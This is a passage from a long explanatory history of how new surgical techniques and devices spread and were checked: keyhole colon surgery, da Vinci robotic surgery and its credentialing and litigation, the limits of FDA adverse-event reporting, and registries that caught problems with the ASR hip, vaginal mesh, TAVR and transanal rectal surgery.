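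Demand for keyhole colon surgery was probably weaker than for keyhole gallbladder surgery, although Ota and Nelson wrote that the small incisions had "significant appeal for both patients and surgeons" and that the operation could quickly become standard. Keyhole surgery shortened the hospital stay by one day for patients in the COST trial, whereas it spared a typical gallbladder patient about 20 days of disability. People with cancer also had a more pressing concern than recovery time, and hospitals could not use the new method to attract people who would otherwise have put off surgery.

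### What the wait cost

Ten years passed between the American society's statement and the COST results, and nearly six between NICE's two decisions. To avoid a danger that turned out not to exist, most patients in that time had an incision of about 18 centimeters when 6 might have been enough, which meant more pain and a longer hospital stay.

Surgeons in England did about 12,000 planned colorectal cancer operations a year. If half of those patients could have had keyhole surgery, each going home 2.6 days sooner, the restriction kept patients in the hospital for roughly 15,600 extra days a year. This is an upper limit, because there were far too few trained surgeons to operate on that many patients.

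Adopting keyhole surgery before the trials reported would have carried a risk that nobody could yet measure. If it had raised recurrence by three percentage points, the largest increase consistent with COST's results, the same 6,000 patients would have had 180 more recurrences a year, many of them fatal. Before the trials, surgeons could not rule out a larger increase, and a later trial in cervical cancer found that keyhole surgery lowered survival. Waiting was reasonable given what surgeons knew in 1994, even though the patients who waited gained nothing from it.

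The wait could have been shorter. CancerNetwork had expected the trials to report in 2001. COST enrolled only about three patients a year at each of its hospitals, and at twice that pace it could have finished recruiting roughly three years sooner.

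## 2000 to 2017: the spread of robotic surgery and who trained the surgeons

In July 2000, while the colon cancer trials were still enrolling patients, the FDA cleared da Vinci, a surgical robot made by the California company Intuitive Surgical. The technology grew out of a US military effort in the late 1980s to let surgeons treat wounded soldiers from a distance.

The surgeon controls every movement of this kind of robot with hand controls and foot pedals, sitting at a console a few feet from the patient and looking into a magnified three-dimensional display. Mechanical arms hold the camera and instruments inside the patient. They copy the surgeon's hand movements on a smaller scale and without the tremor, and the instruments bend at the tip like a wrist. Ordinary keyhole surgery is harder because the picture is flat and the instruments are stiff. The robot removes both problems, but the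 surgeon still has to recognize the anatomy and decide what to cut.

### Clearance through 510(k)

Intuitive had to show that da Vinci was substantially equivalent to devices already on sale. Innolitics' *Intuitive Surgical Endoscopic Instruments*, a copy of the clearance file, lists those devices as ordinary keyhole instruments and an earlier Intuitive control system. The company argued that the scissors, forceps and other tools on the robot's arms were "essentially identical" to standard ones. It also submitted a randomized clinical study, which most 510(k) applicants do not, but the public summary gives none of the results. The FDA cleared the robot for keyhole operations such as gallbladder removal, and in 2001 for prostate removal.

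The clearance described the users as "trained physicians" without defining the training. The FDA had twice asked Intuitive how it would train surgeons, and the company had described a three-day hands-on course and a 70-item exam. By 2002, Intuitive had cut the course to one day and replaced the exam with a ten-question online quiz, according to Rabin's 2013 *New York Times* report, *Salesmen in the surgical suite*. An FDA spokeswoman told Rabin that the agency cannot require a training program as a condition of this kind of clearance.

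### Why hospitals bought it

By 2013, 1,371 American hospitals had bought at least one da Vinci surgical robot, each costing about $1.5 million. Insurance Journal's *Marketing, Not Medicine, Boosts Robotic Surgery* (2013) reports that surgeons used robots in more than 350,000 US operations in 2012, 60% more than in 2010.

Intuitive sold the robot partly as a way to attract patients. One of its executives co-wrote a 2008 book chapter telling hospitals that the robot's "primary investment value" lay in new surgical referrals. The company gave buyers a marketing kit with radio material, television clips and web pages. Researchers at Columbia University found that 44% of hospital websites promoted robotic gynecology, while only 1.6% mentioned possible complications. Paul MacKoul, a Maryland gynecologist who could remove a uterus through two small cuts in 45 minutes without a robot, began losing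 patients in 2011 because less experienced colleagues who used to refer patients to him had started using the robot and were operating on those patients themselves. He said many patients thought the robot did the operating itself and that this made it better.

General surgeons adopted the robot later. Sheetz, Claflin and Dimick (2020), in *Trends in the Adoption of Robotic Surgery for Common Surgical Procedures*, used a registry of 169,404 patients at 73 Michigan hospitals, in which trained staff had recorded the surgical method from the operative reports. The robot's share of general surgery rose from 1.8% in 2012 to 15.1% in 2018. For groin hernia repair it rose from 0.7% to 28.8%, but for complex cancer operations only from 2.1% to 3.9%. The robot's wristed instruments should help most with difficult work in tight spaces, so surgeons adopted it fastest where patients probably had little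 to gain from it.

Robotic surgery has continued to spread, from 8.6% of gastric bypasses in 2015 to 44.0% in 2024, according to *Procedure-specific outcomes of robotic versus laparoscopic Roux-en-Y gastric bypass and biliopancreatic diversion*.

### No better and dearer, or harmful

Two large American studies used hospital records to compare robotic with ordinary keyhole surgery. Jason Wright and colleagues (2013) found that the robot's share of hysterectomies for noncancerous conditions rose from 0.5% to 9.5% in three years, with complication rates similar to those of keyhole surgery, according to the review *Robotic Surgery in Gynecology*. Jeong and colleagues (2017) compared the two methods in 23,753 patients who had a kidney removed between 2003 and 2015.

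The ROLARR randomized trial enrolled 471 patients with rectal cancer at 29 hospitals in ten countries. Its main measure was how often surgeons had to switch to open surgery. *What Do Randomised Trials Reveal About Robotic Surgery?* (Geropoulos, Massias and colleagues, 2025) summarizes the results.

| Study | Outcome | Robotic | Keyhole | Extra cost of the robot per patient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
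| Wright and colleagues, hysterectomy | Any complication | 5.5% | 5.3% | about $2,200 |
| Jeong and colleagues, kidney removal | Major complication | 3.5% | 3.8% | about $2,700 |
| ROLARR, rectal cancer | Switch to open surgery | 8.1% | 12.2% | about $1,100 |

Chance could explain all three differences in outcome. In the two studies of hospital records, surgeons had also chosen which patients got the robot. ROLARR avoided that problem, and *Exploring and adjusting for potential learning effects in ROLARR* reports that every surgeon in the trial had to operate by both methods, so the results do not simply reflect better surgeons in one group. But the trial was small for its purpose, with about 235 patients in each group. Its result is compatible with anything from nearly ten fewer switches to open surgery per 100 patients with the robot to one more.

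These studies suggest that the robot cost more than keyhole surgery and was no better. The averages in the table do not show that patients did worse with the robot than they would have without it, though they could hide danger in a surgeon's first few cases. Evidence of harm emerged later for some operations. In 2019 the FDA warned against using the robot for breast and cervical cancer, and Medicare data have since linked it to more bile duct injuries in gallbladder surgery.

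Later evidence favored robotic surgery for rectal cancer. The REAL trial randomized 1,240 patients at 11 Chinese hospitals to robotic or keyhole surgery. Geropoulos and colleagues report that cancer returned in or near the pelvis within three years in 1.6% of the robotic group and 4.0% of the keyhole group, and that complications were also less common in the robotic group. REAL included only tumors in the middle and lower rectum, where keyhole instruments are hardest to maneuver. In groin hernia repair, a simpler operation, a trial with 102 patients found no significant difference in pain, quality of life or recurrence, but it was far too small to detect a rare injury.

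The value of the robot also depends on which operation it replaces. *Comparative analysis of Robotic-Assisted, Laparoscopic, and open radical nephrectomy* reports that the median hospital cost of removing a kidney was $13,950 with keyhole surgery, $16,771 with the robot and $17,821 with open surgery. Open surgery also had the most complications. The robot may therefore be a good purchase if it spares patients the long incision of open surgery, but it is harder to justify if it replaces keyhole surgery.

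In Michigan, robotic surgery seems mostly to have replaced keyhole surgery. Sheetz and colleagues followed 23 hospitals for four years before and four years after each hospital's first robotic general surgery operation, though some may already have had a robot for other specialties. Keyhole surgery's share had been growing by 1.3 percentage points a year, but afterwards it shrank by 0.3 points a year. Its average share fell from 53.2% in the first four years to 51.3% in the second. If the earlier growth had continued, the later average would have been about 58%. The difference of about seven points between the projected and actual averages equals most of robotic surgery's average share of 8.8%.

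This projection is rough, because the growth of keyhole surgery might have slowed anyway, and Sheetz and colleagues did not estimate what would have happened without the robot. The exception was groin hernia repair, where keyhole surgery's share rose after the robot arrived and open surgery's fell from 74% to 60%.

### The manufacturer's course and the hospital's permission

Hospitals decided which surgeons could use the robot, and they relied heavily on the manufacturer's course. Intuitive's *Technology Training TR100* (2020), a timetable for one version of the course, lists a single day of simulator practice and laboratory work on positioning and controlling the robot. The company maintains that it teaches only the technology. Intuitive (2023) stated that its training "does not convey certification, credentialing, or privileging" and that hospitals and medical boards were responsible for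 these.

This division of labor is reasonable if the hospital then tests whether the surgeon can operate safely with the machine, but few hospitals did. Huffman, Rosen and colleagues (2020), in *Are current credentialing requirements for robotic surgery adequate to ensure surgeon proficiency?*, reviewed the policies of 42 American hospitals. Most required a training course and between one and ten proctored cases, with an average of 3.2. New York's 1992 order on keyhole gallbladder removal had required ten. The hospitals' policies rarely mentioned objectively assessing the surgeon's performance or monitoring patients' outcomes.

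*Credentialing and Patient Safety in Robotic Gynecologic Surgery* reports surveys from 2013 and 2021. In both years, most fully trained gynecologists said they had needed one to five proctored cases before using the robot independently, but the share who thought a surgeon needed more than 20 cases rose from 29% to 70%. In *Expert Consensus Recommendations for Robotic Surgery Credentialing* (Stefanidis, Huffman and colleagues, 2020), an expert panel recommended that hospitals review video of the surgeon operating and grant privileges only to those who met defined standards of proficiency.

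Internal emails that Rabin obtained from lawyers in a suit against Intuitive show that the company's sales staff pushed for fewer proctored cases. In 2009 a sales representative told a hospital in Billings, Montana, that its requirement of five supervised operations was "on the high side", and officials replied that they would probably reduce it to three. In 2011 a regional manager, whose area had done five robotic operations against a target of 36, urged the sales team not to let proctoring or credentialing "get in our way". A company spokeswoman told Rabin that Intuitive did not make recommendations about who was qualified. Some sales representatives testified that surgeons needed to use the robot often to keep up their skills, which is true, but the sales team's pay also depended on a quarterly quota of operations.

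Intuitive could have insisted on higher training standards. For most of this period it sold the only robot the FDA had cleared for these operations, so untrained surgeons could not have gone to a competitor, as they could have for keyhole instruments in 1990. But Intuitive earned more when more surgeons used its robot, and it required only two proctored cases.

### Taylor v. Intuitive Surgical

The emails came from a suit over an operation at Harrison Medical Center in Washington State, which the state Supreme Court's majority opinion describes in *Taylor v. Intuitive Surgical, Inc* (Owens, 2017). On September 9, 2008, the urologist Scott Bildsten used a da Vinci to remove Fred Taylor's cancerous prostate. Bildsten had done 80 to 100 open prostate removals but only two with the robot, both supervised by a proctor. Harrison accepted two proctored operations as enough, while two other hospitals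 in the state required three and four. Experts testified that surgeons need 150 to 250 operations to become confident with the robot.

Intuitive advised surgeons to start with simple cases, to choose patients with a body mass index below 30 and no earlier lower abdominal surgery, and to tilt the patient steeply head down. Taylor had a body mass index of 39 and had undergone three such operations, and because of his weight, Bildsten did not tilt him steeply. Taylor suffered a rectal tear during the operation. Bildsten switched to open surgery, and another surgeon repaired the tear. The operation lasted more than 13 hours, according to Rabin. Taylor was left incontinent, wearing a colostomy bag, and unable to walk without help. He died about four years later, and a doctor testified that the complications had hastened his death.

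The hospital and Bildsten settled before trial. Bildsten said in a deposition that nobody had warned him that a patient of Taylor's weight was a poor candidate, but in 2013 the jury found that Intuitive had not been negligent in its warnings to him. Taylor's widow, Josette, appealed, arguing that the company also had a duty to warn the hospital.

Intuitive relied on the learned intermediary doctrine, under which a manufacturer that properly warns the doctor does not have to warn the patient, because the doctor is responsible for passing the warning on. Intuitive argued that warning the surgeon was enough for the hospital too. In February 2017 the court rejected this argument. State law requires manufacturers to supply warnings with a product, and the hospital had bought the product. Owens reasoned that a hospital needs to know a machine's dangers to decide who may use it, just as both an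 airline and its pilots need the aircraft manual. The surgeon has no duty to pass warnings on to the hospital and so cannot serve as the intermediary. The court threw out the verdict and ordered a new trial. It also held that the jury should apply strict liability to the warnings, which means a plaintiff does not have to prove the company was careless.

Justice Barbara Madsen agreed that Intuitive owed the hospital a warning but dissented because she thought only the hospital could sue over it. Josette Taylor had already settled her claim that the hospital should not have credentialed Bildsten. *Washington Supreme Court Extends Medical-Device Manufacturers' Duty to Warn* (Miller, 2017), a lawyer's commentary, called the ruling a "significant and unwarranted expansion" of the duty. Even the state's hospital association had filed a brief supporting Intuitive.

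The ruling could improve credentialing in a limited way. For example, a committee that knew of the warnings could bar surgeons from choosing obese patients for their first unsupervised cases. But the ruling does not require manufacturers to train surgeons, since Taylor's lawyers had dropped that argument, and it does not make hospitals require more proctored cases. It also applied only one state's law and came more than eight years after the operation. By then, surgeons were using da Vinci for about 84% of prostate removals in the United States.

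### MAUDE and the missing count

The FDA's main source of information on injuries involving the robot was a public database called MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience). Manufacturers, importers and hospitals must report certain suspected device problems to it, and clinicians and patients can report them voluntarily. For *Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery* (2016), Alemzadeh, Raman and colleagues used language-processing software to find and sort the reports on surgical robots from 2000 to 2013. They found 10,624 reports, including 144 of deaths, 1,391 of injuries and 8,061 of malfunctions. In some cases, broken or burnt pieces of instruments fell into the patient. About 98% of the reports came from manufacturers and distributors.

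The robot did not necessarily cause the deaths recorded in MAUDE. The reports attributed half of the 86 deaths reported up to 2012 to the ordinary risks of surgery and 7% to mistakes by the surgeon or staff. They gave no usable explanation for almost a third.

Other harm reached the database late or not at all. KFF Health News' *As Robot-Assisted Surgery Expands, Are Patients And Providers Getting Enough Information?* describes a study in the *Journal for Healthcare Quality* that found 245 incidents reported to the FDA over nearly 12 years, including 71 deaths. By searching other databases, the researchers also found eight cases that had been reported late, inaccurately or, in five of them, not at all. These cases show that the system missed serious events, but not how many, because the researchers could find only cases that were recorded elsewhere.

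Even complete reports would not give a rate without a count of operations. The number of reports depends on three things:

reports = operations × events per operation × share of events reported

The FDA received 3,697 adverse event reports on the da Vinci robot from January to early November 2013, compared with 1,595 in all of 2012, according to CMAJ, the Canadian medical journal. The increase could mean that surgeons were doing more operations, that the operations had become more dangerous, or that people were reporting a larger share of the events. Intuitive replied that it had only recently learned of many of the events, some of them years old. The company had also changed how it reported broken instrument cables, and news coverage had probably prompted more people to report. The FDA had warned Intuitive in July 2013 about inadequate reporting, so the earlier figures may have been too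 low.

Alemzadeh and colleagues used operation counts from Intuitive's annual reports and investor presentations to calculate a rate of about 83 reported injuries and deaths per 100,000 operations, which changed little after 2007. They treated this rate as a minimum. Hospitals that had published their own records found malfunctions in an average of 3% of robotic operations, more than six times the rate in MAUDE. The share of events reported was unknown, so a steady rate of reports could not establish that the risk was steady. It also could not show whether robotic surgery was safer than keyhole surgery.

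A registry would supply the missing count. Sheetz and colleagues suggested that Medicare consider paying for robotic surgery only if hospitals contribute data on their patients, an arrangement called coverage with evidence development. Medicare had already used a similar condition to create a registry for carotid artery stents.

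## 1999 to 2021: what registries caught in hips, heart valves, mesh and rectal surgery

A registry records how many operations were done, a figure that MAUDE, the FDA's database of device reports, lacked for surgical robots. Researchers need several things besides this count to detect a dangerous device, and then somebody has to act on what they find.

### What a registry needs to detect harm

A registry has to include every case, because surgeons with poor results have the most reason to leave cases out. The Australian Orthopaedic Association's registry of joint replacements started in September 1999 and covered the whole country by 2002. All hospitals that replace joints contribute data, and *Outcome of primary resurfacing hip replacement* reports that the registry checks its entries against health department records, so it captures almost every hip operation.

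Each entry also has to identify the exact device. Suppose one brand of hip implant fails in 10.9% of patients within five years, while other brands of the same type fail in 4%. If that brand has a tenth of the market and the registry records only the type of implant, the overall failure rate will be 4.7%, and probably nobody will notice anything wrong.

The registry must then link each operation to the patient's later outcomes, even at another hospital. A patient with a painful implant may consult a different surgeon, so the surgeon who implanted it may go on believing it works well. Researchers also need a comparison rate, ideally from patients who had a competing device or the older operation in the same years.

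Finally, someone must be able to stop or restrict the device's use. The people who run a registry can often only publish their findings, but a manufacturer can withdraw its product, a regulator can ban it, and an insurer can refuse to pay for it.

### Adding up failures one operation at a time

A yearly report can miss a sudden change. A CUSUM chart, short for cumulative sum, is a running total that someone updates after every operation. *Attaining competency and proficiency in minimally invasive mitral valve repair* gives the simplest formula, in which X is 1 for a failure and 0 for a success, and p is the accepted failure rate:

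S = sum of (X − p) over all operations so far

Each failure raises the total by nearly 1 and each success lowers it slightly. If failures occur at the accepted rate, the total stays near zero.

Marc de Leval, a children's heart surgeon in London, and several colleagues applied this method to de Leval's own results in *Analysis of a cluster of surgical failures* (1994). He performed the arterial switch, an operation on newborns whose two main arteries are connected to the wrong sides of the heart. After a long run with very few deaths, several babies died close together, and he wanted to know whether this was bad luck. He also counted near misses, in which a baby survived but had to go back on the heart-lung machine, because they could give an earlier warning than deaths alone. He retrained with a colleague, and his results improved.

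The following figures are invented, but the pattern is similar. The accepted death rate is 5%.

| Operations | Deaths | Deaths expected at 5% | Running total at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 40 | 1 | 2.0 | −1.0 |
| 41 to 46 | 2 | 0.3 | +0.7 |
| 47 to 52 | 2 | 0.3 | +2.4 |

Five deaths in 52 operations are not clearly abnormal. A surgeon with a true death rate of 5% would have at least that many about 12% of the time. But the same surgeon would have four or more deaths in a given set of 12 operations only about 0.2% of the time. The chart shows the change as a steep climb after the 40th operation.

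Almost every long surgical career includes a bad run, so judging a surgeon on the worst 12 operations anyone could find would be unfair. Users of these charts therefore choose an alarm line in advance. *Risk-adjusted observed minus expected cumulative sum (RA O-E CUSUM) chart for visualisation* explains that a low line produces frequent false alarms, while a high one delays the real ones.

The simple total also lets a surgeon who starts well build up credit, like the −1.0 in the table, which later failures must cancel before the total looks bad. In the version for raising alarms, the score cannot fall below zero, so no credit builds up. This version can also use each patient's predicted risk instead of the fixed 5%, so that surgeons who accept sicker patients do not look worse for it. In simulations, Steiner and Woodall (2016), in *Debate*, found that it detected changes in the rate of harm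 much better than a popular running total with no such floor.

Even with a good chart, it is hard to judge one surgeon on a rare harm. A surgeon who removes 100 gallbladders a year and injures the bile duct in 0.5% of patients instead of 0.2% causes only 0.3 extra injuries a year. The same excess across 100,000 operations causes 300 extra injuries. A registry is therefore much better at finding a faulty device or operation than a surgeon with a high injury rate.

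### The ASR hip

In a metal-on-metal hip, a metal ball moves against a metal socket. Surgeons treating younger patients liked the design partly because it let them resurface the hip, capping the worn ball of the thigh bone instead of cutting it off. This saves bone for a later operation. Johnson & Johnson's subsidiary DePuy introduced its Articular Surface Replacement (ASR) in July 2003, with one version for resurfacing and another for total hip replacement.

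As the metal surfaces wore, they released tiny particles of cobalt and chromium, which could inflame and damage the tissue around the joint. Some patients had unexplained pain. *Framing the failure of medical implants* reports that others had no symptoms even though blood tests suggested that the hip was failing.

The Australian registry reported in 2007, and again in 2008, that DePuy's ASR hip implant had a high rate of revision, meaning a repeat operation to replace or repair the implant. The joint registry for England and Wales reported the same problem in 2009. DePuy stopped selling the ASR in Australia late that year and recalled it worldwide in August 2010. *Living with a recalled implant* estimates that about 93,000 patients had received one by then. The recall came three years after the Australian registry's 2007 report. *Long-Term Outcomes of Articular Surface Replacement (ASR) Implant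 in Hip Arthroplasty* dates the registry's preliminary findings to 2005, which would make the delay five years.

A later analysis of the Australian data found that 10.9% of ASR resurfacings needed revision within five years, compared with 4% of other resurfacings. A trial would have needed only about 220 patients per group to detect this difference, by the same formula that gave about 6,100 per group for bile duct injuries. But it would have had to follow them for five years, and thousands of other patients would have received the implant in the meantime. The registry was already following those patients, so it could warn surgeons even though no one had planned a study of the ASR.

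An individual surgeon had little chance of noticing the problem. Someone who implanted 50 ASRs would expect five or six revisions in five years instead of two, and might not hear about all of them.

The failure rate did not prove that the implant was at fault. *Predictive factors affecting long-term survivorship of ASR metal-on-metal total hip arthroplasty* lists other suspected causes, including the patient's sex and badly positioned parts, so a manufacturer could plausibly blame the surgeons. But competing resurfacings that surgeons fitted in the same years failed less than half as often. Even if the ASR was only harder to position correctly, that was a good reason to use a different implant.

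DePuy recalled the ASR three years after the warning. If it sold the device at a steady rate, about 35,000 of the 93,000 patients received it after the end of 2007. If all of them faced the extra risk seen in resurfacing, the delay led to roughly 2,400 avoidable revisions within five years. Surgeons who read the 2007 report could have switched to another brand without waiting for the company to act.

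### Vaginal mesh

No registry was following the women who received vaginal mesh in England. In the late 1990s, surgeons began using strips of polypropylene mesh to treat stress urinary incontinence (leaking urine when coughing or exercising). They also used larger pieces for prolapse, in which the pelvic organs drop into the vagina. The mesh helped many women, but in others it wore through the vaginal wall or caused lasting pain, sometimes years later. It was hard to remove because tissue had grown through it.

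These harms are harder to count than hip revisions. A woman in pain might see her family doctor, a pain clinic or a different surgeon, who might not connect her symptoms with the mesh. The FDA warned doctors about complications in October 2008, after manufacturers sent it more than 1,000 reports in three years, but it had no reliable count of the women at risk.

In February 2018 the British government announced a review, led by Baroness Julia Cumberlege, of how the health system responds when patients raise concerns about a treatment. The review covered mesh and two drugs that women had taken in pregnancy. On its early advice, the health department paused the use of mesh for incontinence and prolapse on July 10, 2018, and set six conditions for lifting the pause, according to HQIP's *Interim Database Feasibility Report* (2019), a study of how to build a mesh database. The conditions included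 training and accreditation for surgeons, a national database and compulsory reporting of complications.

The final report, *First Do No Harm*, appeared in July 2020. The review could not establish how many women had received mesh because full data did not exist, according to LaingBuisson News' *Data from private providers should feed into pelvic mesh registry*. The National Health Service had published an audit of its hospital records in 2018, but critics said it underestimated long-term complications. The review wanted a registry that also covered private hospitals.

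Rosa International, a campaigning website, says 92,000 women in England received mesh between 2007 and 2015. Even if that figure is accurate, the number harmed would be 920 if the complication rate was 1% and 9,200 if it was 10%. A regulator might respond to the lower rate with better warnings and to the higher one with a ban. The review accepted that mesh might still have a place in treatment, but nobody had the data to say which patients it suited. The pause therefore applied both to women who might have done well with mesh and to those it would have injured.

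The government gave its final response on July 26, 2021 (Thompson and Rowe, 2021, *The Cumberlege Report “First do no harm”*). NHS Digital, the health service's data agency, has since developed a pelvic floor registry. The registry can follow new patients from their operations onward, but it cannot recover good records for most of the women who had mesh implanted in the previous 20 years.

### Medicare's condition for heart valves

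The United States started a registry for a new kind of heart valve as the device came into use, and tied payment to the registry. In aortic stenosis, the valve between the heart and the body's main artery is narrowed. Transcatheter aortic valve replacement (TAVR) spares patients open-heart surgery because doctors thread a new valve through a blood vessel, usually from the groin, and open it inside the old one.

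On May 1, 2012, Medicare agreed to pay for TAVR under coverage with evidence development. CMS, which runs Medicare, names the approved registry on its page *Transcatheter Aortic Valve Replacement*. The national societies of heart surgeons and cardiologists run the registry together.

The agency revised the conditions in June 2019 but kept the registry. According to CMS's *National Coverage Analysis (NCA) Proposed Decision Memo*, the registry had to be national and audited, enroll consecutive patients, accept every manufacturer's valve and follow each patient for at least a year. It had to track outcomes including deaths, strokes, kidney injury, repeat valve procedures, new pacemakers and quality of life. A surgeon and a cardiologist both had to examine the patient and take part in the procedure.

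Hospitals also had to show that they did enough heart procedures:

| Requirement in 2019 | Hospital starting TAVR | Hospital already doing TAVR |
|---|---|---|
| Open-heart operations | at least 50 in the previous year | no separate minimum |
| Aortic valve procedures | at least 20 in the previous two years | at least 50 valve replacements a year, including 20 by catheter |
| Procedures to open blocked heart arteries | at least 300 a year | at least 300 a year |

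A hospital with an established program could also meet the valve requirement by averaging its numbers over two years. These rules had far more force than SAGES's 1990 advice to hospitals on keyhole gallbladder surgery, because a hospital that broke the rules risked not being paid by Medicare, and most people who need a new aortic valve are old enough to be on it.

Carroll and colleagues (2020), in *STS-ACC TVT Registry of Transcatheter Aortic Valve Replacement*, analyzed the registry's records of 276,316 patients treated between 2011 and 2019. The share who died within 30 days fell from 7.2% to 2.5%, partly because doctors began treating healthier patients, so the fall does not measure how much the procedure itself improved. The share who needed a new pacemaker hardly changed, at about 11%. Walter, in *Strokes after TAVR remain a problem*, describes registry data published in October 2026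 in which the stroke rate had leveled off despite better valves. Strokes in the hospital were more common with self-expanding valves and when doctors did not insert the valve through the groin.

Researchers also used the registry to test the volume requirement. *Procedural Volume and Outcomes for Transcatheter Aortic-Valve Replacement* (Vemulapalli et al., 2019) found that, after adjusting for differences between patients, 3.19% of patients died within 30 days at the hospitals doing the fewest procedures, compared with 2.66% at those doing the most, a difference of about five deaths per 1,000 patients.

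Critics said that the volume rule kept other patients from getting a valve at all. Before the 2019 revision, three California physicians asked Medicare to reconsider the rule because it prevented smaller hospitals from offering an alternative to open surgery, according to Citeline's *CMS Is Taking Another Look At Its TAVR Coverage Rules*. The objection is serious because the disease is dangerous if untreated. In a large American study cited by Medicare, about 45% of patients with severe untreated stenosis died within four years, according to Money Talks News' *Medicare Just Reversed a 14-Year Rule That Made Heart Patients Wait* (2026).

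Whether the rule saved lives depends on how many patients it kept from treatment. Moving 1,000 patients from the smallest programs to the largest would save about five lives if all of them still received a valve. If going without a valve raises a patient's risk of death by 20 percentage points, the benefit would disappear if more than about 27 of the 1,000 went untreated because they didn't make the journey. The registry can't show how many did, because it records only patients who received a valve.

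MedTech Dive reports that Edwards Lifesciences, the leading manufacturer, later asked Medicare to drop the evidence condition and other criteria that the company considered outdated barriers to care. Edwards stood to sell more valves, but patient groups made similar requests, including the Alliance for Aging Research in its *Public Comment on Proposed National Coverage Determination for Transcatheter Aortic Valve Replacement* (2026). The Society of Thoracic Surgeons (2026) wanted to keep the condition because the valves' durability and long-term results were still uncertain. They remained so after 14 years partly because the rules required only one year of follow-up from a registry that was supposed to study durability.

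In June 2026, Medicare proposed to end the condition for patients with symptoms and to remove the hospital volume requirement. The proposal did not explicitly require hospitals to take part in a registry, according to *CMS Proposes Updates to TAVR National Coverage Determination* from the American College of Cardiology (ACC, 2026). SCAI, a society of cardiologists who do these procedures, surveyed its members, and nearly 68% wanted to keep registry reporting (*Proposed TAVR NCD Released*, 2026). In July, the three main heart societies, ACC, SCAI and STS (2026), asked Medicare to keep registry participation mandatory.

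Zenopa's *CMS Extends TAVR Medicare Coverage in Win for Edwards* (2026) reports that Medicare's final decision, issued in September 2026, ended the evidence condition for patients with symptoms. Medicare would also cover patients with severe stenosis but no symptoms for the first time, provided doctors continue to collect evidence about them. A trial of 901 such patients had found that they did better with an early valve than with monitoring. Limiting the condition to the group with less evidence makes sense, but if hospitals stop reporting their other patients, defects in new valve models could take longer to find.

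### Rectal cancer surgery through the anus

To remove a rectal cancer, surgeons usually take out the rectum together with the fatty tissue around it, which contains the lymph nodes. The lowest part of the rectum lies deep in the pelvis and is hard to reach from the abdomen, especially in men and obese patients. In transanal total mesorectal excision (taTME), the surgeon also works upward through the anus. Early reports suggested that this gave better access and might remove the cancer more completely.

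Norwegian surgeons began using transanal total mesorectal excision (taTME) for rectal cancer around 2014. Norway stopped the operation in 2019 because cancer was returning in the pelvis unexpectedly often and soon. A national audit of 157 patients found that the cancer had returned there in 7.6%. *Innovation in gastrointestinal surgery* reports that in eight patients the cancer was extensive or had returned in several places. The join between the two ends of bowel had leaked in 8.4% of the patients who had one, compared with 4.5% in a national surgical registry.

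The 7.6% figure understates the risk because many patients had only recently had surgery. Wasmuth and colleagues (2020), who published the audit, allowed for this and estimated a recurrence rate of 11.6% at 2.4 years, compared with 2.4% for other patients in Norway's colorectal cancer registry. Unlike surgeons during the early alarm about keyhole colon surgery, the Norwegians had both a count of operations and a comparison rate.

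In July 2020 the British colorectal surgeons' association recommended a "pause for reflection", citing the Norwegian results. Fearnhead, Acheson and colleagues (2020), in *The ACPGBI recommends pause for reflection on transanal total mesorectal excision*, write that the main cause for alarm was that tumours recurred in several places at once.

Surgeons disagreed about whether the technique or the learning curve was to blame. The best evidence for the learning curve comes from the Netherlands, where surgeons had introduced taTME with structured training and proctoring. *Locoregional recurrences after transanal total mesorectal excision of rectal cancer during implementation* reported recurrences in 12 of 120 patients (10%) across the first ten operations at each of 12 hospitals. In a longer series of 266 patients at four hospitals, the rate was 5.6%, or 4.0% excluding each hospital's first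 ten cases. These percentages imply six recurrences among the 40 early patients and nine among the other 226.

This comparison is useful because it follows the same hospitals over time. Some of the fall may not be real, because the later patients had less time for their cancer to return. But another Dutch audit, *The learning curve of transanal total mesorectal excision for rectal cancer*, accounted for follow-up time in 624 patients at six hospitals and still found that experience affected the risk of recurrence.

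Good results elsewhere also suggest experienced teams can do the operation safely. In *Association of Transanal Total Mesorectal Excision With Local Recurrence of Rectal Cancer*, a study of 608 patients at eight busy Canadian hospitals, 96% were free of local recurrence after three years, about the same as in trials of ordinary keyhole surgery. *Surgical Outcomes, Long-Term Recurrence Rate, and Resource Utilization in a Prospective Cohort* argues that the worrying reports reflected the inexperience of surgeons, most of whom had done fewer than ten taTMEs on their own. Yet 7.2% of the 165 patients treated by the study's own two highly experienced surgeons had leaks. That is not much below the Norwegian rate, though hospitals define leaks differently.

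Busy hospitals that publish their results are not typical, and hospitals with poor early results may have stopped using taTME. The pattern of recurrences also suggests a problem specific to the technique. The surgeon stitches the bowel closed below the tumor before cutting into the pelvis from below, and some surgeons suspect that a leaking stitch lets cancer cells escape. If so, both sides are partly right, because the technique created a new way to spread cancer and beginners were more likely to spread it that way.

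Norway had good reason to stop taTME, whichever explanation was correct. Its surgeons had done 157 operations in about four years, so few hospitals could have gained much experience. The Dutch results show that even proctored beginners had a high recurrence rate. A larger country could reasonably have limited taTME to a few busy hospitals instead, and accepted that each new team's first patients would still face some additional risk.

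### How long detection and action took

Most of the dates are approximate, and for mesh the first official warning came from the United States.

| | First use | Warning | Action | First use to warning | Warning to action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASR hip | July 2003 | 2007, Australian registry | August 2010, worldwide recall | 4 years | 3 years |
| Vaginal mesh in England | late 1990s | October 2008, FDA notice | July 2018, pause | about 10 years | about 10 years |
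| taTME in Norway | about 2014 | by 2019, national audit | 2019, national stop | about 4 to 5 years | under a year |

How long a harm takes to detect depends partly on how soon it appears. In the Dutch patients, cancer returned after an average of 15 months, while an implant can take several years to fail. Mesh injuries could also appear late, but that hardly explains a ten-year delay in detection, and the review still lacked basic figures after 20 years.

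The time from warning to action depended largely on who received the warning. In Norway, the surgeons who learned of the recurrences were part of the small profession doing the operation, and they could return to an established alternative. The Australian registry had to persuade a company to withdraw a product it sold worldwide. The mesh warnings didn't include a complication rate, so manufacturers and surgeons could argue that serious complications were rare, and patients had to campaign for years before the government acted.

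## 2006 to 2026: cervical cancer surgery and a trial that reversed practice

Surgeons treat most early cervical cancers with a radical hysterectomy, which removes the uterus, the cervix, part of the vagina and some of the surrounding tissue. They usually remove the pelvic lymph nodes too. The open operation cures more than 80% of patients, but it needs a long cut and recovery is slow.

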